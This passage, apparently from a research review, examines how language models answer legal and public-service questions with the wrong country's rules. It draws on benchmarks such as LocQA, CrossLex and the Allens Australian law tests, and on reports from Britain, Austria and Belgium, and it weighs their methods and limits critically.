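The second study, *Location Not Found* (Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues, 2026), covers many more languages. It introduces LocQA, a set of 44 questions whose answers depend on the place, such as "What is the mandatory duration of parental leave?" Others ask for the emergency phone number or the retirement age. Annotators translated the questions into 12 languages and recorded the answers for 49 places where people speak those languages. The translators had to keep each question ambiguous. In Hebrew, for example, they had to use the general word for a parliament instead of "Knesset", which would have pointed to Israel. The researchers then tested 32 models, giving them only the question.

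LocQA measures US bias by subtraction:

US bias = observed share of US answers − expected share of US answers

The observed share is the proportion of questions for which the model's response includes the American answer. The expected share is how often that answer is also correct in the places linked to the language. Subtracting the expected share is necessary because the American answer can also be the local one. LocQA lists 21 as the drinking age in both Indonesia and the United States, so a model that replies "21" to a question in Indonesian may be giving the Indonesian answer.

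If four countries share a language and one of them has the same answer as the United States, the expected share for that question is 1/4. A model that gives the American answer scores 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, and one that does not scores −0.25. Mor-Lan and colleagues average these scores over the questions in each language, and then over the 11 languages other than English. Across all the models, the American answer appeared in 50 per cent of responses, compared with an expected 26 per cent, so the average bias was 0.50 − 0.26 = 0.24. The bias of individual models ranged from about 0 for Falcon 3 to 0.42 for Grok 4.

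The one-quarter figure counts every response that includes the American answer, even alongside the correct local one, so it doesn't measure how often a model assumed the user was in the United States. A model that listed the rules of ten countries would get a high score without assuming any of them. The breakdown by type is more useful for a public service.

| Type | Share of responses | Example from the study |
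|---|---|---|
| Intrusion: the American answer appears beside a correct local one | 17.5% | A question in Korean about "my" international phone code gets the codes of South Korea, the United States and Japan |
| Selection: the model prefers the local option that matches the American one | 8.7% | A question in Spanish about the emergency number gets 911, which is right for Mexico and wrong for Spain |
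| Erasure: the American answer replaces the local one | 6.5% | A question in French about when "the constitution" was signed gets the date of the US Constitution |
| Framing: the model uses the United States as a point of comparison | 1.4% | A question in Spanish about verb forms gets a comparison with English |

Erasure is the closest of these to a jurisdiction mismatch, and it is much rarer than the headline score suggests. In the French example, the model named the United States, so a reader could see what had gone wrong. Selection is harder to judge because 911 is a correct answer for someone in Mexico City but a dangerous one for someone in Madrid. Intrusion mostly makes an answer longer, though a hurried reader could pick the wrong line.

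These figures depend on an automatic judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers checked 80 of its judgments by hand and agreed with 92 per cent of them. The judge found no usable answer in 18.2 per cent of responses.

LocQA's "Law" group has a US bias of only 0.05, against 0.30 for the group on the state and country, but this does not show that labour law is safe from US bias. The Law group has only three questions, on jaywalking, pepper spray and paid holiday. Two of them have yes-or-no answers, which often match the American one by coincidence, so the expected share of matches is already 54 per cent. The question about parental leave is in the group with the highest bias.

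A second measure compares countries that share a language. For each country, the researchers divide its share of the matches in a model's responses by its expected share in the answer key. A result above 1 means the model gives that country's answers more often than expected. In French, France was above 1, while Haiti, Mali and the Democratic Republic of Congo were below it. In Spanish, answers from the United States, Spain, Mexico and Argentina were overrepresented relative to those from Honduras, Bolivia, Nicaragua and El Salvador.

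Countries with more speakers tended to score higher, but the effect levelled off. Ten times as many speakers added only about 0.19 to the score, and the number of speakers, measured on this logarithmic scale, explained 41 per cent of the variation. Other factors must matter too, because Congo has tens of millions of French speakers and still scored low. The amount of text a country puts online is an obvious candidate, but the study did not test it.

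LocQA does not include Tamil, but if the same pattern holds, a model that reads our worker's question in Tamil will lean towards India.

### What happens when an assistant translates the question first

Wang and Suresh's results suggest that a translate-retrieve-translate assistant may switch the assumed country from China to the US when it translates a Chinese question into English. When the prompt was in Chinese, the models used China's rules about half the time and American rules almost never. When it was in English, they used American rules much more often and China's rules hardly ever.

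This is an inference, because neither study ran a translation pipeline. Wang and Suresh compared prompts that a person had written in two languages. A working assistant would use machine translation, and its documents and instructions would also affect the answer. If the search finds the right Chinese regulation and the passage includes where it applies, the model's default may not matter.

The effect of translating a question into English would also depend on the model's instructions. With the one-answer prompt, 53.3 per cent of Chinese answers used China's rules, while 74.5 per cent of English answers used American rules. Without a system prompt, English answers most often compared several countries, and only 28 per cent settled on one, compared with 52 per cent of Chinese answers. In that case, translating into English could be safer for a Chinese speaker in Malaysia.

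*CulturALL* (Lin, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing the translation step directly. Its 2,610 questions, written in 14 languages about 51 regions, cover everyday problems that require local knowledge, such as visas and shopping. Lin and colleagues translated the questions into English and found that Gemini 2.5 Pro, with web search, answered 44.48 per cent correctly in the original languages and 36.40 per cent in English. They suspect that translation removed some of the cultural context. They tested this with only one model and did not record how many of the extra errors described the wrong country. Some of those errors may be simple mistranslations.

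There is better evidence that the language of a question affects the content of the answer. In *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture*, Jain and Chopra (2026) gave five small and medium-sized models 20 general requests for advice in six languages. The requests covered subjects such as health and business and gave no hint of a country. Jain and Chopra translated the answers into English and had another model classify their cultural context. That model could still connect most of the answers with the language of the original question.

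Translation could also make facts harder to recall. Aggarwal, Tanmay and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models' Factuality Depends on the Language of Inquiry*, asked models to match cities, artists, festivals and other subjects to their countries. Llama 3 70B got 2.4 per cent wrong when the question was in the country's own language and 9.9 per cent wrong in other languages. The smaller Llama 3 8B got 4.6 and 25.8 per cent wrong. But the other languages include Swahili and Thai as well as English, and the models generally did well in English. Translating a question into English therefore probably raises the error rate by less than these averages would imply, and should raise it by even less when the assistant has the right document.

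Keeping the original language wouldn't reliably give the right country either. A restaurant worker in Chicago who comes from Fujian and asks about overtime in Chinese needs the Illinois rules. A model that assumes China would give her the wrong rules, while translating her question into English might produce an American answer by luck. Wang and Suresh make the same point about immigrants, international students and people who grew up speaking a family language. The problem is larger for Spanish, which LocQA alone links to 20 places. A Spanish-speaking voter in Arizona, for example, needs Arizona's election rules.

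Prompting models in the local language improves their judgements only slightly, even about ordinary customs. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) compares models' ratings of everyday behaviour with survey results from different societies. The main test used English prompts. When the researchers repeated it in local languages for 16 of the societies, the error fell by only 0.02 to 0.11 points on the rating scale. In a closer check of four societies, local-language prompts made models distinguish more sharply between societies, but for two of the four models these distinctions were no more accurate.

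So translation into English would tend to harm people who live where most speakers of their language live, and it might help migrants, especially those in the United States. A national public service has many more users in the first group, so the change is a bad one on balance. Our worker is in neither group. The model may assume India if it is given her question in Tamil, and the United States if it is given the English translation. Wang and Suresh recommend that a model ask for the location or say whose rules it is describing, which would help in either case.

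### Where the defaults may come from

The most obvious possible explanation is the training text. Much of the English text on the web comes from the United States, so a phrase such as "income tax" often appears near the names of American agencies. A model trained to predict such text may then answer an English question about income tax with American details. Similarly, Chinese words for public institutions may appear mostly in text about mainland China. Wang and Suresh propose this explanation and note that only about 8 per cent of Llama 3's training text was in languages other than English, but that figure does not show that the mix of languages caused the default.

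Word counts in web text only partly match the assumptions models make. In *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (Miao, Zhu and Shwartz, 2026), models had to guess a user's country without any clues. Most often they declined, but when they named one, it was usually the United States. When they had to state a price, they nearly always used dollars. "USD" appeared 113 million times in the text that the researchers searched, about twice as often as all the other currencies in the study combined. But word counts don't explain why the same models preferred metric units, since American-style units were about as common for size and more common for speed.

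The other main possible cause is the training that comes afterwards. A developer first trains a base model to predict text and then tunes it to follow instructions, often using people's ratings of its answers. If most of those people live in the United States or share assumptions common there, their ratings could favor American answers.

Mor-Lan and colleagues compared base models with tuned versions of the same models. Tuning raised US bias in every model family but generally reduced the bias between countries that share a language. It also made models list more answers to each question, and this increase correlated strongly with the increase in US bias (0.95). Much of the increase in US bias may therefore come from longer lists that include the United States. Including the United States in a list is a milder problem than assuming the user lives there, and it is not evidence of who rated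 the answers.

*It's the humans, not the data* (2026) makes a stronger case against this later training. It compares base and tuned versions of seven models from the United States, France and China, in three languages, and concludes that geopolitical bias enters after the first stage of training. The language of the prompt can then amplify it. But the study is only indirect evidence about default jurisdictions, because it used multiple-choice questions about geopolitics, and a model that favours one country's government may not assume that a user needs that country's labour law.

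A third possibility is that companies add hidden instructions about location to their online services. This can't be the whole explanation, because Wang and Suresh found the same pattern when they ran Llama 3.1 8B and both Qwen models on their own computers, where no company could add instructions.

Training text probably creates the association between a language and a country, and later training affects how readily the model mentions other countries. In LocQA, larger base models had more US bias than smaller ones before any tuning, which fits this account. It is still a guess, because none of these studies tested it by changing only the mixture of countries in the training text and checking whether the default jurisdiction changed.

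### What a model can recall but leaves out

A model can default to the wrong country's answer even when it has learned the right one. In *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, and it answered orange. When they asked about pumpkins in Japan, it correctly answered green.

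To measure this gap, the researchers used questions with two options, one that fitted the United States and one that fitted a country such as Turkey, Russia or Bangladesh. A question might ask which of two first names is more common "here". They then compared two ways of asking:

gap = accuracy in English with the country stated − accuracy in the local language without it

The gap was usually more than 10 percentage points. It was 37 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 20 for the 70B version, and it reached 68 for one small multilingual model in Bengali. With Gemma 2 9B, stating the country raised the share of local answers from 43 to 100 per cent on questions about cities, and from 61 to 91 per cent on questions about names. The models had the local information but often did not give it when the language of the question was the only clue to the country.

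The comparison is encouraging for assistants that translate questions into English, because the better results came from English questions. The sentence "I live in Turkey" made the difference. If an assistant knows the user's country, it can add it to the translated question and may do better than a model that reads the original question with no country given.

When Veselovsky and colleagues put one local word (the name of a dish, currency, city or object) in front of the question, the gap fell sharply for every model and language. If this also holds for legal questions, a translator that keeps "Poya" in our worker's question could achieve much of the same effect as naming Sri Lanka. However, the study tested names, cities and customs, and its models date from 2024.

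The team also found a way to get more local answers without naming the country. They recorded the numbers inside Gemma 2 9B as it processed questions that stated a country, subtracted the numbers for the same questions without one, and added the average difference while the model answered other questions. This raised the share of local answers about cities from 43 to as much as 80 per cent, which strengthens the case that the model already had the information. However, a public service that rents a commercial model usually cannot alter it this way.

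GPT-4o declined to answer 64 per cent of the city questions when no country was given. Declining lowered its test score, but would be sensible in an assistant that advises on maternity leave.

Newer models still have trouble using what they can infer about a user. Miao and colleagues wrote conversations with clues to the user's country, such as a purchase from the French retailer Fnac, followed by a question about a picture. When asked to name the country, the best model in each family was right about 80 per cent of the time with one clue and nearly always with two. But the same models were much less reliable at answering in that country's units or currency. The larger models closed most of the gap when told to work out the user's background before answering. So an assistant could have enough evidence to identify Sri Lanka and still give another country's answer, unless it is instructed to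 use that evidence.

Mor-Lan and colleagues also repeated LocQA with the place stated, in prompts such as "Locale: Mexico. What is the currency?" More accurate models tended to give the American answer in a larger share of their remaining errors. The correlation was 0.49 across all models and 0.64 among those that got more than 70 per cent of the questions right.

Better models made fewer errors of any kind, so this does not mean that they made more American errors in total. The judge also had instructions to record the American answer when a response mentioned it only as a comparison, so some of these cases may not be true substitutions. But some American answers remained after the prompt named another country.

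## Does naming the country solve the problem?

If the question names the country, the model no longer has to guess it. It still has to recall that country's rule and not confuse it with other countries' rules. A person can remember that one of three countries lets a minor cancel a contract but forget which one. In LocQA's test, some answers were still American when the question stated the place, a possible sign of this problem. *CrossLex* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested both abilities on the same sets of facts.

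### One purchase under three laws

CrossLex, which came out in August 2026, covers the law of China, California and Germany. Its main example is a 16-year-old who buys an online membership. In China, the contract's validity may depend on whether the buyer's guardian ratifies it. In California, the contract may stand unless the minor cancels it. In Germany, it may need a legal representative's consent beforehand or approval afterwards. The Chinese and German answers are so similar that a model could easily swap them and still sound sensible.

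The team chose 55 legal issues that arise in all three places, from contract, consumer, criminal, family and labour law. For each issue they prepared seven sets of facts, 385 in all, and kept out words that would give away a country. Qwen-3.6-Plus, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, then turned these into candidate questions, of which 6,149 survived checking. The questions set three tasks:

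- **One named country.** The question names a jurisdiction and the model picks the right conclusion for it from several options.
- **Joint choice.** Each option gives a conclusion for all three jurisdictions, and the model picks the option that is right throughout.
- **Matching.** The model receives a pool of conclusions and has to assign one to each jurisdiction.

A question about the online membership that names one country might ask only what German law says. In the matching task, the model would have to match "the minor can cancel" to California and each of the two rules about guardians to the right country. Many of the wrong options are real rules from another of the jurisdictions.

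### How far the matching scores can be trusted

The table shows the percentage of correct answers for six of the 17 models tested. The last column gives the share of matching questions on which the model assigned the right conclusion to each country.

| Model | One named country | Joint choice | Matching, all three right | Matching: China / California / Germany |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 99.6 | 98.1 | 43.7 | 47.6 / 46.6 / 50.7 |
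| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100.0 | 99.1 | 40.5 | 45.3 / 42.4 / 45.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98.3 | 98.7 | 86.9 | 91.8 / 95.3 / 95.5 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 97.8 | 99.6 | 71.8 | 79.5 / 89.9 / 94.4 |
| GLM-5.2 | 97.8 | 99.1 | 62.7 | 78.0 / 88.1 / 82.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.1 | 97.0 | 27.6 | 42.4 / 77.8 / 66.0 |

When a question named one country, the large models rarely answered incorrectly. GPT-5.6 appears to have got only one of 231 questions wrong. On the matching task, its score fell to 43.7 per cent, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell from 100 to 40.5 per cent. Yang and colleagues call this a "binding gap", meaning that the models have learned the rules but mix up which country they belong to.

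That may be right, but the tasks differ in other ways. A matching answer counts only if all three assignments are correct. If Claude were right 98.3 per cent of the time for each country, and its errors were independent, it would get all three right about 95 per cent of the time (0.983 × 0.983 × 0.983). It scored 86.9 per cent, so the stricter marking accounts for some of its fall. The same calculation for GPT-5.6 gives nearly 99 per cent, so the stricter marking accounts for almost none of its fall.

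The joint choice also requires three correct conclusions, and GPT-5.6 scored 98.1 per cent on it. But a model that sees complete sets of answers can rule out several sets if it is sure about one country. The matching task gives less scope for ruling out answers this way. It also relies more on facts that the researchers selected because the three laws lead to different outcomes in those cases.

GPT-5.6's errors follow an odd pattern. A model that confuses China with Germany should still get California right, so its scores for single countries should be well above its score for all three. Llama's scores fit this pattern, but GPT-5.6's single-country scores are only three to seven points higher than its score for all three. If the columns cover the same questions, GPT-5.6 got every country wrong in at least 42 per cent of them, and Gemini did so in at least 48 per cent. Llama also beat GPT-5.6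 by 31 points on California in the matching task, although it scored slightly lower on Californian law when the question named the state.

Confusion about the law would not normally produce this pattern. Perhaps the two models misunderstood the instructions or gave answers that the scoring program could not read. The published scores do not separate unreadable answers from wrong ones.

The question screening adds to the doubt. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2 answered every candidate question without seeing the answer key, and the team kept a question only if all three agreed and cited suitable law. Legally trained reviewers then checked the remaining questions. The screening probably raised the scores for one named country, because it removed questions that such models found hard. It should have raised the scores on the matching questions too, yet the successors to GPT-5.5 and Gemini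 3 Pro got fewer than half of those right, even though the earlier models had to agree on each one for it to be kept.

Scoring errors can easily look like differences between legal systems. Ovcharov (2026), in *Multi-Legal-Bench*, gave models the same tasks on court decisions from France, the Netherlands, Poland, the Czech Republic and Lithuania. An earlier version of the paper reported scores as low as 0.3 per cent for identifying the form of a Czech judgment, because the scoring program checked for "usneseni" and marked the correct spelling, "usnesení", as wrong. After this was fixed, the same models scored between 69.8 and 93.1 per cent, and Ovcharov withdrew the claim that models could not understand the Czech labels without examples.

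Nobody has shown that CrossLex has a fault like this, and someone with the raw answers could check quickly. Until then, the results for Claude, Qwen and GLM are probably a better guide than those for GPT and Gemini. The first three still lost between 11 and 35 points, and their errors look more like real mix-ups. So models are probably worse at matching a rule to the right jurisdiction than at knowing the rule, but the gap may be much smaller in the best models than the drop in GPT-5.6's score suggests.

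### Right conclusions with incomplete citations

CrossLex also asks each model to cite the law behind its conclusion. It combines the two results in a score called Grounded Joint:

score for one question = (1 if the conclusion is right, otherwise 0) × citation F1

Citation F1 compares the model's citations with those in the answer key. It combines precision, the share of the model's citations that are in the key, with recall, the share of the key's citations that the model gave:

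F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the question is whether the 16-year-old's purchase is binding in Germany, and an invented key lists sections 107 and 108 of the German Civil Code, on consent and later approval. A model reaches the right conclusion and cites section 108, section 110 and an article of the Chinese Civil Code. One of its three citations is in the key, so precision is 1/3. It cited one of the key's two sections, so recall is 1/2. F1 is then 2 × 1/3 × 1/2 divided by 5/6, or 0.4, and the model scores 1 × 0.4 = 0.4. With the wrong conclusion, it would score 0 regardless of its citations.

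Citing the Chinese article lowers the model's score exactly as much as citing the extra German section. A low score therefore shows that the citations differ from the key, but not that they come from another country.

On questions that named one country, Claude averaged 59.6 per cent and GPT-5.6 averaged 59.8, although both almost always reached the right conclusion. On the matching task, Claude scored 45.2 per cent and GPT-5.6 scored 16.0. Some answers may have lost marks unfairly, since more than one provision can support a conclusion. When legal experts rechecked the search results for 30 questions in *CanLegalRAGBench*, the benchmark of Canadian case law, they found that a fair number of the documents counted as wrong under the answer key were relevant.

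Yang and colleagues then tried two ways of improving the score. In the first, a keyword search fetched legal texts for the model to use. This sometimes helped models choose the right answer but did little for the combined score. The second was fine-tuning, or training a model further on examples of the task. Fine-tuning small models on CrossLex's own training questions substantially improved their citations and combined scores, and some approached or overtook much larger commercial models.

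This is weaker evidence for fine-tuning than it seems. The researchers kept all questions about one set of facts together in either training or testing, but each of the 55 issues has seven such sets, which could be split between the two. The supporting laws depend mostly on the issue, so a small model could do well by memorising which provisions go with each issue. It is unknown whether the model would cite the right law on a new issue. A public service would also have to retrain the model when the law changed, whereas a search needs only the new document.

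### Which task is closer to a public service?

Whether naming the country solves the problem depends on what the assistant does before the model starts writing. If the assistant has established that our worker is in Sri Lanka and searches only Sri Lankan documents, the model's task is similar to answering the questions that name one country. The scores on those questions are encouraging for large models but less so for smaller ones. Qwen3-8B, which a ministry could run on its own computers, got 94.8 per cent of the Chinese questions right but only 57.1 per cent of the German ones. Naming Germany cannot help a model that has not learned German law, so a service with a small model depends much more on its search.

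If the search returns Sri Lankan, Indian and American passages together, the model has to decide which rule belongs to Sri Lanka. This is closer to matching, but the service needs only one correct match and CrossLex requires three, so the scores for each country are more relevant than the score for all three. Claude's scores for each country were between 91.8 and 95.5 per cent, or roughly one error in every 12 to 22 questions, which is still a lot for advice about someone's pay. The comparison is loose because CrossLex's matching questions came without documents, while a retrieved passage may indicate which country it is from.

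CrossLex did not test a mixed search. Its search program first identified the country in the question and then searched only that country's laws, so the model never had to choose between a German passage and a Chinese one. A fairly simple experiment would test this by giving a model passages from all three places, naming one place, and counting how often the model uses a passage from the wrong one.

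Whether naming the country solves the problem would depend largely on whether each passage names its origin. Ovcharov tested something similar with labels for types of court document. In one task, telling Dutch judgments from advisory opinions, the text often contained the answer. A keyword scan without any language model scored 96 per cent, against 50 per cent for always giving the same answer. When Ovcharov replaced the telltale words with a blank marker, the score of the model Qwen3 32B fell from 99.8 to 52.3 per cent, close to chance. Claude Sonnet 5's score barely changed, at 99.9 per cent.

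Eight of the nine models lost significant accuracy on at least four of the six tasks that Ovcharov masked in this way. Even the models that did well on the masked Dutch documents seem to have used the name of the office that issues the opinions, which the masking left in place. The tasks used labels for documents within a country, so the numbers do not apply to passages from different countries. Still, the results are another reason to label every passage with its country rather than rely on the model to recognise the style of a Sri Lankan statute.

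The same study shows why scores can be hard to compare between countries, since a task with the same name may test different things in each. Models had to predict the outcome of French cases from the facts, but 93 per cent of the French decisions came from the Cour de cassation, the highest ordinary court, which reviews how lower courts applied the law and does not retry the facts. A low French score might therefore reflect that court's role more than a model's knowledge of French law. CrossLex avoids much of this problem by using the same facts throughout.

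Passages on the right subject seem most likely to mislead a model. Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *Fine-grained Claim-level RAG Benchmark for Law*, introduced ClaimRAG-LAW, a set of 317 questions on the EU's data protection regulation in English and Luxembourg's civil code in French. They split each answer into single statements and traced each one to the passages the model had received. When GPT-5 answered questions about the EU regulation using passages found by keyword search, 47.5 per cent of its statements lacked support in the answer key but came from passages that were at least partly relevant, and only 1.4 per cent came from irrelevant ones. For Luxembourg's civil code, the figures were 28.7 and 3.7 per cent.

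Many of those statements may be true details that the key left out, so counting them does not measure the rate of legal error. But the pattern suggests that a notice about public holidays would do our worker little harm, whereas an Indian guide to maternity leave could easily supply the answer because it is on her subject. ClaimRAG-LAW cannot test this directly, because Das and colleagues searched the two laws separately and only three of the 317 questions depend on place or date. The differences between the two sets of results are also hard to attribute to jurisdiction, since the language and length of the articles changed along with the law.

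A builder could try to catch foreign rules by having a second program compare the answer with local law. Das and colleagues tested such a checker, built on a 2023 version of GPT-4. It caught one of the seven statements that contradicted the EU regulation and eight of the 24 that contradicted the Luxembourg code. A newer model would probably do better, but the sample is too small to show how reliable such checks are.

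### Smaller jurisdictions and borrowed law

China, California and Germany all have a great deal of legal material online, but Australia has less. The law firm Allens began testing chatbots on Australian law in 2024. Its lawyers wrote 30 questions of the kind clients ask and marked the answers themselves. The chatbots were told to answer from an Australian perspective, but many answers drew on British and EU law. When asked about rights in a price index, GPT-4 referred to an EU database right that does not exist in Australia.

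Some models made foreign cases look Australian. Gemini 1.0 cited "Navitaire Inc v Jetstar Airways Pty Ltd", a case that does not exist, with an Australian court reference. The real case is English, *Navitaire Inc v EasyJet Airline Co.*, and involves a British budget airline rather than an Australian one. Llama 2 gave an invented Australian reference for a real decision of the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court.

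Those models are long out of date, but the firm repeated the test a year later. *Breakthroughs and pitfalls* (Stiel, Chen and Tridgell, 2025) announced the second edition in June 2025 and described the test as annual, though no 2026 edition appears to be public. The second edition asked newer models, including GPT-4o, OpenAI o1 and DeepSeek R1, the same 30 questions three times each. The standing prompt, which Allens (2025) prints in its methodology, told every model to answer "applying Australian law".

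The answers were better overall, but some still applied foreign law. One question was about how a court would interpret a patent on gene editing. Nearly every answer used the "doctrine of equivalents", which can extend a patent to things its wording does not strictly cover. According to Allens, this doctrine is part of the law in countries such as the United States and the United Kingdom, but not in Australia. In one answer, GPT-4o correctly wrote that the doctrine was not Australian but applied it anyway, claiming that a Canadian case had influenced Australian courts.

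A live web search did not reliably prevent wrong-country answers. When the lawyers asked about a contract in Parramatta, a suburb of Sydney, Gemini 2.0 relied mainly on a Canadian legal wiki. Its only primary source was a 1962 English case.

The Allens test also named the country, but its results look much worse than CrossLex's scores for one named country. Most of the large models in CrossLex are at least a year newer, which may explain some of the difference. But Llama 3.3 70B dates from 2024, like OpenAI o1, and still got 96.1 per cent in CrossLex, so age doesn't explain all of it. The format may also matter, because a CrossLex model chooses one option, while an Allens answer runs to several paragraphs in which foreign law can appear. A public service is closer to Allens in this respect. But the firm did not count how many answers used another country's law, and its questions were hard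 ones for commercial lawyers, so the test gives no error rate for simple questions about leave.

Allens noticed less American law than British and EU law in the 2024 answers, and suggested that models may have learned that Australian lawyers consider British sources more suitable than American ones. If something similar happens with Sri Lanka, naming the country would remove the American answer about maternity leave more readily than the Indian one, because Indian law seems closer to Sri Lankan law.

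*CanLegalRAGBench* provides some similar evidence from Canada. Every question in it that named a place did so in its opening words, such as "I am in Yukon", and the search covered decisions from all over the country. The three systems tested agreed with the experts' answers somewhat less often for the smaller provinces and territories than for Ontario (40 per cent against 45 for Gemini, and 36 against 46 for Qwen). These differences are small and could have other causes, such as harder questions.

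Only about four of the 1,117 documents (0.4 per cent) came from Yukon. In one answer, the system attributed a decision of the Supreme Court of British Columbia to the Yukon courts, apparently to suit the question. This was the only such error among the 25 claims the researchers examined, and the benchmark's figure of 4 per cent for mistaken jurisdictions is based entirely on it. The system was wrong about which court made the decision, but citing it was reasonable because a Yukon court might well find it persuasive.

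The same thing could happen to our worker. Suppose the assistant adds "Sri Lanka" to her question, but the search finds only the Indian guide. A reliable model would reply that it has no Sri Lankan source. A less reliable one might present the Indian rule as Sri Lankan to match the question, and answer, "Under Sri Lankan law, you are entitled to 26 weeks." She would have less reason to doubt this than an answer that named no country.

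## What has gone wrong in legal advice and legal aid?

Only one study seems to have measured how often chatbots use the wrong country's law when ordinary people ask for legal help, and its tests date from 2023. Advisers and regulators have since described errors without counting them. Some legal assistants are in use with no published error rate.

### The Open University's six questions

The Open University, a British distance-learning university, runs a free online law clinic. For *ChatGPT, I Have a Legal Question?* (2024), Ryan and Hardie, both qualified lawyers, chose six problems that people often bring to the clinic and wrote a question about each in everyday words. They put the questions to the free ChatGPT 3.5, the paid ChatGPT 4, Microsoft's Bing and Google's Bard. No question named a country, though one mentioned a sum in pounds. Ryan and Hardie marked the answers against the law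 of England and Wales.

Of the 24 first answers, ten were too generic, six were wrong in law, five (21 per cent) used the wrong jurisdiction's law, and three were correct. The wrong jurisdiction was usually the United States. Of the 14 answers that were not too generic, five used the wrong jurisdiction's law. With so few answers, the true wrong-jurisdiction rate among all answers to such questions in 2023 could easily have been 10 per cent or 40 per cent.

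All five seem to date from May 2023, when Ryan and Hardie asked about divorce, dismissal during pregnancy and a faulty washing machine. In October they asked about a noisy neighbour, an online purchase and child maintenance, and ChatGPT warned more often that the law depends on where the user lives. They call this an improvement, but the models may have improved less than it appears, because the questions had also changed and the one with the pound sign was in the October batch.

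ChatGPT 4 gave three of the five answers that relied on American law, although it scored highest for legal accuracy overall (73 per cent, against 57 for ChatGPT 3.5). ChatGPT 3.5 mostly avoided the error by being vague. A service that chose its model by accuracy alone could have picked the one most likely to assume American law.

The pregnancy question is the closest to our worker's. The user had lost her job a month earlier because she was pregnant, and asked whether she could challenge this. ChatGPT 4, Bing and Bard all based their answers on American law. Bing suggested speaking to an "attorney" and filing a lawsuit, and three of its six references were American. An English reader might notice "attorney" as a sign that the answer was American. In a translate-retrieve-translate assistant, the return translation would probably remove that clue by using the ordinary Tamil word for a lawyer.

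In *We asked ChatGPT for legal advice*, a plain-language summary for the university's news site, Ryan and Hardie write that when an answer was based on American law, this was often neither stated nor obvious, which makes those answers silent mismatches.

The researchers then asked, where necessary, "Is there any English law which covers this problem?" The answers then usually included some English law, but the advice could still be poor. On the pregnancy question, Bing and Bard now cited the Equality Act 2010 but left out the right to claim automatic unfair dismissal, the three-month time limit that then applied, and the need to contact the conciliation service ACAS before starting a claim. Bard told the owner of the washing machine to complain to a "Consumer Protection Agency", which the UK does not have, and repeated this advice after the follow-up question, alongside the correct English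 statute. A member of the public would also have to suspect a problem with the first answer before asking about English law.

An answer for the right country can still be too broad. The chatbots used the phrase "the law of the UK" on ten of the 24 occasions, four of them after the researchers had asked about English law. Scotland has its own divorce law, yet ChatGPT 4 described its divorce answer as UK law, so someone in Glasgow would reasonably think it applied to her. Recording only "United Kingdom" as the user's location is not enough to establish the jurisdiction for a divorce question.

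### Later tests in Britain

Nobody appears to have repeated the Open University test with newer models. The closest test is by the consumer organisation Which?, reported in Laughlin's *Can you trust AI?* (2025). In September 2025, Which? researchers asked six AI tools 40 questions about money, law, health and consumer rights, and its experts marked 228 responses. The tools often missed differences between the parts of the UK, particularly on legal questions.

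Laughlin's list of recurring faults does not mention American law. Perhaps newer tools assume the United States less often, but they may also have detected that the testers were in the UK, and some questions mentioned British institutions such as the tax authority, HMRC. Which? did not publish a count of answers from the wrong jurisdiction, so its test can't show whether the 21 per cent has fallen.

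Models have become better at answering questions about English law. In Linklaters' *The LinksAI English law benchmark (Version 2)*, the top mark rose from 4.4 out of 10 in October 2023 to 6.4 in February 2025. These marks don't measure whether models assume English law applies when a question names no country.

### Reports from Austria and Belgium

The clearest recent report of wrong-country advice involves Germany and Austria, which share a language. In The Local's *Why AI can give you the wrong advice about your employment rights* (2026), the Lower Austrian Chamber of Labour, which advises workers, says AI tools commonly mix up the two countries' employment law. Much more employment advice in German comes from Germany than from Austria, and the two countries use many of the same terms. For example, *Kündigung* means dismissal in both, but the rules for it differ.

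Advisers have noticed a pattern, which is stronger evidence than a single anecdote but does not show how often the problem occurs. Almost 60,000 workers sought the chamber's help with employment and social law in the first half of 2026, but the report does not give the number who had consulted a chatbot or the number who had received German rules. The chamber also sees only people who ask for help, and a worker who believes a chatbot's answer that she has no claim may never contact it.

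A case from Belgium looks similar at first. In April 2026, *Flemish Bar's AI reliability warning* in the Law Society Gazette reported that the Order of Flemish Bars had tested AILawyer.be, a website offering free legal guidance. The chatbot claimed that citizens could file their own appeals to the Court of Cassation, Belgium's highest ordinary court, and that the deadline for filing a memorandum was 15 days. In fact, a lawyer with a special certificate has to file, and the deadline is two months.

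The Gazette does not attribute these errors to foreign law. The site ran on Google's Gemini with instructions to play various legal characters, and had no dedicated legal database. The model could have taken the rules from another country, but it could also have confused two Belgian deadlines, used an old rule or made one up. The Flemish Bar had also found outdated information on the site. The case is good evidence that a chatbot can misstate procedure in a way that would ruin an appeal, but it should not count as a jurisdiction mismatch unless someone traces the 15 days to another country's law.

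### Assistants built for one country's law

Builders of legal-aid tools usually try to avoid the problem by choosing the country in advance. For example, *Could generative AI help break down language barriers*, an early 2024 ABA Journal article about Jugalbandi, describes Kishore Kommi, a police officer and former data scientist in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh, who was using Jugalbandi's software to build an assistant in Telugu, the state's official language. Two studies from Bangladesh also tested their systems. In *Mina*, Wasi, Faisal and Islam (2025) built a legal assistant of that name, and in *Assessing the Reliability of Large Language Models in the Bengali Legal Context*, Aftahee, Farhad and colleagues (2025) tested four general models on questions from the public.

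| | Telugu police assistant | Mina | Four general models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source texts | English documents that Kommi prepared | 595 Acts from Bangladesh's official law website | None supplied |
| Languages | Questions and answers in Telugu | Bengali and English | Bengali |
| What fixes the jurisdiction | The choice of documents | The choice of documents, plus instructions to the model | An instruction to answer as a Bangladeshi legal expert |
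| What was tested | No published test | Bar exam questions from 2022 and 2023 | Real questions from a Facebook group |
| What remains untested | Accuracy, translation and wrong-country answers | Clients' questions and the rate of foreign-law errors | The rate of foreign-law errors |

Kommi's assistant is the only translate-retrieve-translate system of the three. He liked the design because he could write all the documents in English and still get answers in Telugu. At the time of the article, police officers were using the assistant to look up information on cybercrime, child sexual abuse and sexual assault so they could help victims. He planned to test it with the public later.

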